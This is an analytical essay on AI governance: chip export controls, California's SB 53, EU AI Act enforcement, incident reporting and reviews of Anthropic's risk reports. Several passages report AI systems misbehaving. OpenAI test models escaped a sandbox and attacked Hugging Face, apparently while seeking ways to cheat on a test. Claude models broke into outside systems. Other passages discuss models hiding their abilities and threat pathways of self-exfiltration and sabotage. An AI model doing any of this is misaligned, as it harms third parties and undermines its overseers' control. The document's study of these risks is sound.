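A researcher could recruit teams of a lawyer, an engineer and a manager to run imaginary AI companies. Each team would earn real money from its company's profits and lose some of it if an inspector caught the team breaking the rules. Every team in the main part of the experiment would have the same duty, to file a safety plan and pay for outside testing before releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

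One group would receive no reason for this duty. A second would read that the duty was meant to stop beginners from making biological weapons with a model's help, with a short account of the steps. A third would read that it was meant to keep watch on the companies that spend the most on AI. All three texts should be equally long, so that any difference between the groups comes from the purpose and not from extra reading.

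| Case given to every team | What the duty requires | What the teams' choices would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train | A plan and testing, both of which cost money | Whether a stated purpose changes compliance with a precise duty |
| A model could stop at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and early tests suggest it can help beginners make a pathogen | Nothing, if training stops there | Whether teams that know the purpose still stop just short |
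| Training took 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a technique that failed took another 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Unclear | Whether teams agree more often when they know the purpose, and whether the two purposes lead them to opposite answers |

Dong and colleagues' score could measure disagreement in the last case. Three more groups would have a vague duty to take "reasonable care" before releasing a powerful model, each with one of the same three versions of the purpose. The game should last several rounds, with a regulator who answers questions and can change the threshold, because real companies expect to deal with their regulator again.

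The group without a stated purpose would still guess one. *Purposes in law and in life*, by de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, reports four studies in which people used the same criteria to attribute purposes to rules as to physical objects. People can often work out what an unfamiliar tool is for, and teams that read about safety plans for large AI models may well think of catastrophes unprompted. The researcher should therefore ask every team at the end what it thought the rule was for. Comparing the two groups given a stated purpose with each other may reveal more than comparing them with the group given none.

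The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. About 23 teams per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the 62% versus 22% in the study of shoes and other everyday rules. Detecting a rise in compliance from 80% to 90% would take about 200 teams per group, or 3,600 people across all six groups. AI companies could hardly spare that many specialists, so most participants would have to come from banks, drug makers and other regulated businesses. If a smaller study found no difference, that would be weak evidence for the prediction that a stated purpose hardly affects compliance with a precise duty, because the study could easily miss a real effect of ten percentage points.

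## How regulated companies responded

In October 2022, BIS set exact limits on the chips American companies could sell to China without a license. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could keep selling there if its chips fell below those limits, much as a developer could stay under a computing threshold by stopping training at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia redesigned its chips that year, and again after BIS changed the limits in 2023. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, many of the promises AI developers have to keep are ones they wrote themselves.

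### Chips designed to fit the limits

BIS's 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a processing score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The processing score is on much the same scale as the total processing performance (TPP) in the later H200 rule. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and chips with slow connections are idle part of the time while they wait for data from other chips.

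Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its interconnect speed is 600 GB/s. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which calculates just as fast but exchanges data at 400 GB/s. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a similarly reduced interconnect speed. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives that speed as 300 GB/s, though other published figures say 400. The H800's processing score was about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it without a license because its interconnect speed was below the limit.

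In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on interconnect speed and adopted a simpler formula, for TPP:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

*M* is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, and *b* is the number of bits. Each step counts as two operations, so the A800's TPP is still 4,992. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license for export to China, including the A800 and H800.

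BIS also set lower limits for chips with high performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The 1,600 threshold applies only to these dense chips, although CSIS describes the change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. None of the new limits applied to a chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The chip's area is about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density (TPP divided by area) is about 2.9. Because BIS no longer limited interconnect speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s interconnect as the H100.

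| Chip | Trillions of operations per second at 16 bits | TPP | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 989 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 989 | About 15,800 | 300 or 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

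The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training, and it takes about 6,700 H20s to match the raw processing power of 1,000 H100s. But running a finished model often depends more on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster, at about 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. CSIS writes that BIS's early controls focused on raw computing power and underestimated the importance of memory speed.

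### Obeying the limits and missing the aim

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the chip rules in December 2024. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying and that some had redesigned their chips to perform slightly below the limits. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, the companies did so "to maintain export revenue".

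Nvidia therefore complied with a precise rule, but BIS clearly didn't get what it wanted, since it restricted the A800 and H800 a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought many of these chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. If the government wanted a general lead in AI, the original rule failed. It is harder to say whether the rule failed at BIS's stated military aim, because there is no good public evidence on how much the chips helped Chinese weapons laboratories.

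In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies against designing chips to get around the limits. If a chip redesigned around a "cut line" let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (quoted by CSIS).

Raimondo was in effect asking companies to respect the purpose of the limits as well as the numbers, but she gave them little guidance. Her warning was about chips that let a buyer "do AI", which almost any data-center chip does, while BIS had written mainly about weapons and surveillance. An Nvidia engineer who took the warning seriously couldn't tell whether a chip with half the permitted TPP would be acceptable. The government was also much slower to act than she promised. BIS announced the new limits about 11 months after the A800 became available, and Nvidia sold the H20 in China for over a year before the government required a license in April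 2025.

The simplest explanation for the redesigns is profit. When the H20 became subject to a license requirement, Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and related commitments. With that much money at stake, Nvidia would probably have designed chips to fit the limits however well BIS explained its fears. BIS had described its concern about nuclear weapons in some detail in 2022, weeks before the A800 appeared.

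Weak enforcement explains smuggling better than it explains the redesigns. CSIS cites investigations that found large smuggling operations, with some orders above $100 million. Smugglers benefit if BIS has too few inspectors, but Nvidia could sell the A800 openly because the rules allowed it. Understaffing might help explain why BIS took a year to restrict the chip, though the agency also had to consult other departments and work out a new formula.

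Nvidia may also have done roughly what some officials intended. CSIS describes a policy called "small yard, high fence", under which the government would restrict only the most advanced chips and let American companies keep selling the rest. Selling China a weaker chip fits that policy. The H20 is a fairly good example, but the H800 is a poor one because it kept all of the H100's processing power.

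CSIS puts much of the blame on the proxy, interconnect speed. It argues that BIS overestimated how much limiting that speed would hold buyers back and underestimated what they could do with large numbers of weaker chips. If BIS had been required to explain why a 600 GB/s limit would stop a dangerous user, somebody might have noticed the problem before Nvidia did, whereas a longer description of Chinese nuclear weapons would not have helped.

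Chinese buyers also exploited exact boundaries in the export rules. BIS restricted equipment for factories making advanced chips more tightly than equipment for factories making older types. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had one factory of each kind, connected by an automated overhead track that carried wafers between them. CSIS considers the two buildings effectively one factory, so a machine sold for the building that made older types could help make advanced chips.

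### Unclear duties and unclear aims

For its 2024 review, GAO analyzed 145 public comments on the chip rules and interviewed four companies, an outside lawyer and two industry associations. It sorted the complaints into ten types, including cost, lost business and a lack of time to prepare.

Several complaints were that the rules were unclear. Companies weren't sure whether some appliances counted as "computers". Commenters said the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Some companies had thousands of suppliers, each with its own interpretation. One company with a factory in China struggled to make its suppliers understand what they could still ship. Some businesses stopped exporting until they had worked out what the rules meant.

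These are problems with the duty, and none of GAO's ten types of complaint was about the purpose of the rules. An exporter can know that BIS fears Chinese nuclear weapons and still not know whether its product counts as a computer. Some commenters even appealed to the purpose, arguing that BIS restricted more technology than its national security objectives required.

This is only weak evidence that companies understood the purpose. GAO asked about difficulties in complying, and a company can comply with a numerical limit without knowing why it exists. GAO also found signs that companies were guessing at BIS's aims. Some stopped doing business with customers they thought might worry BIS, and probably gave up some lawful sales, while chip designers were working as close to the limits as they could. If BIS had explained more clearly which customers it considered dangerous, that might have helped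 the cautious exporters, but it would not have changed whether the A800 fell within the numerical limits.

BIS responded mostly by clarifying the duties. It simplified the processing formula after companies complained about the calculations, published answers to common questions and held briefings. It also created license exceptions, partly to reduce disruption to supply chains. When commenters said the 2022 rule covered too many products, BIS helped settle what the duty was by explaining that it had never intended to restrict telecommunications equipment such as internet routers.

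Some interviewees told GAO that BIS had become better at handling such problems, but they wanted faster answers and a chance to comment before rules took effect. The review doesn't show how much a lack of staff contributed to the delays. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a summary of the review, says GAO planned to examine BIS's enforcement and resources in separate reports.

### OpenAI and the wording of its own framework

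SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by ignoring its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

GPT‑5.3‑Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level, but applied the associated safeguards anyway. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

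OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the wording could seem to require these safeguards whenever it internally used a model with High cybersecurity ability. It said it had meant to require them only when that ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

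The disputed words concern a duty, but a fuller threat model could have helped settle what they meant. OpenAI's system card describes how a model that tried to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research might succeed if it was good at hacking and could work alone for long enough. If OpenAI had this harm in mind, its reading of the framework makes sense. If the framework had connected the safeguard to this pathway, readers could have known about the condition before the release.

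The pathway leaves open what OpenAI should have done when it couldn't measure autonomy well. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones. In the same document, it reported that US government testers had seen the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. With that evidence, whether the model had the autonomy OpenAI was worried about is hard to call either way.

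OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability without being sure, but concluded that the model wasn't autonomous enough to require more safeguards, even though it couldn't measure autonomy reliably. A rule in the framework for handling inconclusive tests would have prevented some of this dispute, even without a better description of the harm.

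Some critics disputed that the wording was unclear. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

Unlike most regulated companies, OpenAI had written the rule it was subject to, so it could announce what the rule was supposed to mean. Nvidia couldn't do this with the 4,800 limit, because BIS had set it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A California court might take a similar approach to a safety framework, and if it didn't, SB 53 would reward companies for vague drafting.

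Profit is a plausible explanation here too. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding, according to Nolan, and more safeguards could have delayed the model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies setting aside safety commitments that conflict with a release. But OpenAI would probably have found the release harder to defend if its framework had plainly required the safeguards, so the framework's ambiguity may have contributed alongside the commercial pressure.

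SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks, and its enforcement was untested. Its fines were also small for a company of OpenAI's size. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The exact figures in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk didn't help resolve the dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework, because the answer didn't depend on how many people might die.

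### xAI and the missing model card

xAI released Grok 4, the model that SaferAI criticized for its missing model card, in July 2025. It published a card about six weeks later.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't explain this well. A company can publish test results it already has without knowing how many deaths count as catastrophic. SaferAI also ranked xAI's framework second of the 12 on describing how harm could come about, although the framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out.

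xAI's promise to share results didn't necessarily require it to share them on the day of release. Nobody could fine xAI for breaking the promise, because SB 53 didn't take effect until January 2026. A company in a hurry to release a competitive model therefore risked little by finishing the paperwork later. A shortage of safety staff could also have delayed the paperwork, but the release alone doesn't show whether xAI lacked the staff or assigned them other work.

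SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or at release. If xAI released a new frontier model without them, California could take it to court. The law replaced a loose promise about timing with a clear duty. That duty would probably do more to prevent another late model card than a better description of the harm would.

### Enforcement in California

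California's first major action against a frontier developer followed a much more serious incident. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test.

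California opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

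The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Prosecutors can use the unfair competition law against business practices that other statutes make illegal, so SB 53 could still matter to the case. But both cited laws are much older and broader than SB 53, and neither requires a threat of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 does not fit the incident well. When a loss of control injures nobody, the law requires companies to report it only in narrow circumstances, and it has no general ban on testing dangerous models carelessly. Its precise definition of harm may therefore have been less useful to prosecutors than a vague standard like public nuisance. If so, the problem is the definition's scope, since an equally precise definition could have included serious cyberattacks that hurt no one.

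By early December 2026, California did not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason, but the state was willing to sue OpenAI over the attack, so a lack of will or lawyers does not fully explain this. The law also leaves much of the detail to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management, and says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed their frameworks should be. Prosecutors will find it hard to prove that a company broke a promise made only in general terms.

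In November, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes other incidents, such as AI agents gaining access to an Australian government health database. Because this is a private lawsuit, it doesn't show how a regulator interprets SB 53.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI's own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such a requirement could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary for safety.

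The cost of monitoring helps explain why a company might not do enough of it voluntarily. In February, OpenAI had acknowledged that its monitoring of models used inside the company happened after the fact and did not itself prevent harm. The models that attacked Hugging Face were different ones in a testing environment, so the safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute might not have stopped them. But the attack suggests that the danger at issue in that dispute is not purely theoretical.

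### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct problems, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

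The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so the AI Office enforces the Act rather than the Code. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described incidents at AI companies as the first test of the rules. The Commission did not appear to have announced a fine under these rules by early December.

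Staffing is a more convincing concern here than in the cases of Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 people. They have to assess scenarios and risk limits that each company writes for itself, which takes more work than checking a chip against a numerical limit. But four months is a short time to investigate and fine a large company, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence of whether 36 people are enough.

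Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. The attack happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking the rules. If OpenAI didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it, the threat of a fine could not have made it report the attack before then, though it might have given the company a stronger reason to monitor its tests.

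In August 2026, the possible penalty under the Act rose from nothing to 3% of revenue, while the definition of systemic risk and the main duties for these models stayed the same. Researchers can use this change to help separate the effects of weak enforcement from those of vague wording. If companies now publish fuller risk assessments and report incidents faster, enforcement probably mattered. If they still interpret "significant" harm in very different ways, the wording is a more likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for the Hugging Face attack, which gave companies another reason to be careful at almost the same time.

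## Whether anyone can tell if the rules work

A rule can do little good even when companies follow it exactly, as happened when Nvidia obeyed the 2022 chip limits. To tell whether a rule works, an evaluator has to compare what happened with what the rule was meant to achieve. Analysts of the chip controls assume different aims and reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. California's SB 53 states its aim much more clearly, but it targets events so rare that an evaluator might not see one in a lifetime.

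### Yardsticks for the chip controls

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) judges the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models, and its share of the chips and servers in the world's AI data centers.

The controls appear to have succeeded in chipmaking. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Without American pressure, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first one in 2019, and according to AI Frontiers, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Instead, China remained a marginal producer.

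The verdict on model quality is that the controls did not seriously slow China down. In mid-2025, models from Alibaba and DeepSeek scored close to American ones on standard tests. The verdict on infrastructure is that the controls succeeded, because Chinese companies had built almost no AI data centers abroad with their own chips. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

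These verdicts differ partly because AI Frontiers compares China's chipmaking with what China would have achieved without the controls, but compares China's models with American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. The controls could have slowed Chinese models even though those models stayed close to American ones.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares two other measures, a country's total computing power and the largest cluster of chips that one of its laboratories can assemble. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, a threefold American lead on the first measure. But the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, equal to only 2% of China's stock, and a cluster of 500,000 would take 11%. CSIS concludes that the national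 total is the wrong measure, since China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to compete.

CSIS also expects that, if current trends continue, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030. China might then struggle to train one even if it put all its chips into a single cluster. The controls could fail for several years and then succeed, if they are judged by whether China can build a large enough cluster to train a frontier model.

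Even if analysts agreed on what to measure, the numbers would still be in dispute. CSIS counted every chip equally, although 1.9 million of China's were supposed to be H20s and a similar model. If they were all H20s, they would have the raw processing power of only about 280,000 H100s. Even that may be too high, since the United States began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025. Estimates of Chinese production vary even more. CSIS projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together, while AI Frontiers cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 in 2025.

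CSIS also left out smuggled chips because it couldn't count them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. A million H100s would have more than three times the raw computing power of all the H20s in CSIS's count.

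### The same facts, different verdicts

By late 2026, an evaluator had at least three facts to work with. Restricted chips had reached China in large numbers. Data centers full of American chips were running Chinese models for customers (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). And Chinese models were still behind American ones. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow 2026) described a shrinking gap in July, but by late November *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported that it could grow to nine months.

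| Aim that the evaluator assumes | Verdict on the facts of late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep advanced chips from China's military | Probably failing, because a weapons laboratory needs only a tiny share of a million smuggled chips |
| Hold back China's chipmaking | Probably working, because Chinese buyers still go to great lengths to get American chips |
| Keep American models ahead | Working to some extent, since the lead is a matter of months |
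| Keep the world's data centers on American chips | Working |
| Keep the world's customers on American models | In trouble, because the American chips also help Chinese models spread |

Smuggling therefore counts as a failure under the first aim in the table but as a sign of success under the second. The data centers Bresnick describes can also be judged a success or a failure, depending on whether the government cares more about who supplies the chips or whose models run on them.

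No evidence could show whether the controls achieved Jake Sullivan's aim of "as large of a lead as possible", because any lead could be larger. BIS gave the H200 rule a more testable aim, which was to keep the destination country's advanced computing from exceeding America's. By CSIS's totals, the United States was easily meeting that aim before the rule existed.

It will also be hard to tell what caused a change in the gap. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies were clamping down on Chinese developers' tactics, which include distillation, at the same time as the Commerce Department introduced its November rule. If Chinese models are a year behind by the end of 2027, the cause may be the chip controls or the measures against distillation.

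### What the government wants the controls to achieve

CSIS blames some of the confusion on the lack of an agreed measure, warning that "without well-defined success metrics, directionality risks becoming drift." Analysts then measure whatever is easy to count, which CSIS calls "legibility theater", and they praise the controls one month and condemn them the next. CSIS's own solution assumes that the United States and China are racing to build artificial general intelligence, so it would be of little use to someone worried mainly about nuclear weapons.

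In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) ask what outcome the government wants and how it should measure success. They can't tell whether the objective is to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions in which it develops.

For example, they cite an estimate that the H200 rule would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The best chip these companies could legally buy before was the H20, which by one estimate is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. A government trying to cap or slow China's progress would have little reason to allow these sales.

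A government trying to shape that progress might allow the sales if they kept Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran doubt this will work. Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, so the H200s may just help China until its own factories catch up. They conclude that the policy doesn't accomplish its "ostensible" goal of keeping Chinese companies on American technology. The criticism is persuasive, but BIS's background section doesn't state that goal. An official who mainly wanted revenue for American companies could accept everything in the memo and still call the policy a success.

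The case for loosening the controls also depends on a threat model. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that a strict blockade might make sense if the United States could use a few years' delay to reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. If superintelligence is not close, the blockade mostly costs American companies sales. In February, Brookings judged that AI progress had stalled. Later events have contradicted that premise, and by September Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) described an apparent acceleration in an already very fast field. Because Brookings stated its premise, readers can see which part of the argument has failed and that the rest now favors tighter controls.

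Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, makes another concern, AI systems that improve themselves, central to the debate. BIS did not mention this danger when it explained the 2022 rule.

None of these measures covers the Chinese military's use of chips, which BIS named as its main concern in 2022. GAO's 2024 review dealt mostly with the difficulties of complying. This is evidence against the prediction that evaluators will measure a harm if the rule states it. The reason may be practical, since a model's test scores are much easier to get than information from inside a weapons laboratory. Evaluators could still learn more about the stated aim than they would from another comparison of chatbots by searching Chinese military purchasing notices for restricted chips, or by checking whether smugglers' customers include the organizations on BIS's lists.

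### Measuring a rare catastrophe through incident reports

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, so an evaluator knows what to look for, but the evaluator can learn little from counting attacks because such catastrophes are rare. It would take about 148 consecutive years without an attack to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 2%.

California therefore depends on indirect evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors write that policymakers who act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. They present SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Under the law, companies disclose the evidence behind their risk management, and public bodies check it.

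An evaluator could test within a few years whether SB 53 produces evidence about AI risks, by checking whether the state receives useful reports and whether officials learn anything from them. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government and decide how to sort through it. But officials could learn a great deal about AI risks even if SB 53 did nothing to reduce those risks or prevent deaths.

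Companies must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent public threat, according to Brookings. The public will learn much less, because the reports are exempt from public records laws and the state's Office of Emergency Services will combine them into an anonymized annual report, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The annual reports start in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. If a report mentions ten incidents, outsiders may not be able to tell whether they happened at ten companies or at one.

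The state may also miss incidents that companies fail to report. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's yearly audits should help, but an auditor can't easily find an incident that the company hasn't noticed.

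Companies can overlook serious incidents even when they search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

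Anthropic's count thus rose from three to four because the company looked harder, even though its models had done nothing new. The same thing could happen across an industry, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that really happened | 20 | 12 |
| Share that companies detected | 25% | 75% |
| Incidents reported | 5 | 9 |

Reported incidents could rise by 80% even as the real number fell by 40%. To tell whether incidents had really increased, California would need to estimate what share of them companies detect. Companies could measure this by planting staged incidents in their own records and counting how many their searches find. Dividing the number of reports by that share would give a rough estimate of the real total.

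Frontier developers would miss some incidents however well they searched. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment showing that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm. The worm changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might never know, because the model would be running on other people's machines. Matias and Zhang call for incident reporting independent of the companies.

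### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU AI Act also requires incident reports, but its definition of a "serious incident" fits AI systems better than models. A system is a finished product, such as software that decides which patients a hospital treats first. A model is a component of such products, and thousands of them may use the same one.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

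- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition works fairly well for the hospital software. If the software ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and the patient dies, the hospital will probably notice, and it knows which company to call.

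The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but these developers may be far from the harm. The developer of the model inside the hospital software may never hear about the patient, and the mistake may come from instructions the software company wrote.

Many important warning signs about models cause none of the listed outcomes. A model might hide its abilities during a safety test, or a thief might copy its weights and not use them for a year. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test, is also hard to classify. A lawyer would have to argue that the platform is critical infrastructure, that the property damage was serious, or that the intrusion broke a law protecting fundamental rights. California's law handles some of these cases better because it can require a report about a deceptive model even if nobody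 is hurt.

The EU's Code of Practice partly fills the gap. Signatories have to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning about them. But the incidents they have to report still don't match the harms the Code tells them to assess. Harmful manipulation, for example, is one of the Code's four named risks, but a campaign that misled millions of voters would count as a serious incident only if it also led to one of the four outcomes that define one, most likely a breach of fundamental rights. An evaluator who relied on incident reports could therefore learn much more about faulty products than about manipulation.

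### A claim that reviewers could test

Cotra argues that companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report partly does this. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, sets out a threat model and defends eight numbered claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm, and that the threat modeling itself is sufficient.

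This structure lets a reviewer accept some of the claims and reject others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

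How long a risk stays low depends on why it is low. Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, the model is able to cause the catastrophe, and the safeguards fail. With invented probabilities of 20%, 5% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.5%. If a later model raises the second probability to 80% and the others stay the same, the risk rises to 8%. A company that credited its safeguards for the original 0.5% would be badly surprised. Anthropic does list among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

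The reviewers needed a pathway and a set of claims to reach these conclusions, and a casualty threshold would not have helped them much. This supports the prediction that when a catastrophe is rare, a stated pathway is more useful to evaluators than a severity threshold. Still, Anthropic's claims depend on phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and two people can agree that something is "somewhat unlikely" when one means 10% and the other 40%.

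METR published two other reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, both about the risk that AI will automate research and development (R&D). It reviewed the February report in May (METR, 2026) and the August report in November (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Each time, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk but found a problem.

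| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of the conclusion | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated R&D | Catastrophic risk was very low | Agreed, relying partly on other evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Catastrophic risk was low | Agreed as a best guess | The evidence couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November, automated R&D | Catastrophic risk was low | Agreed | The models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

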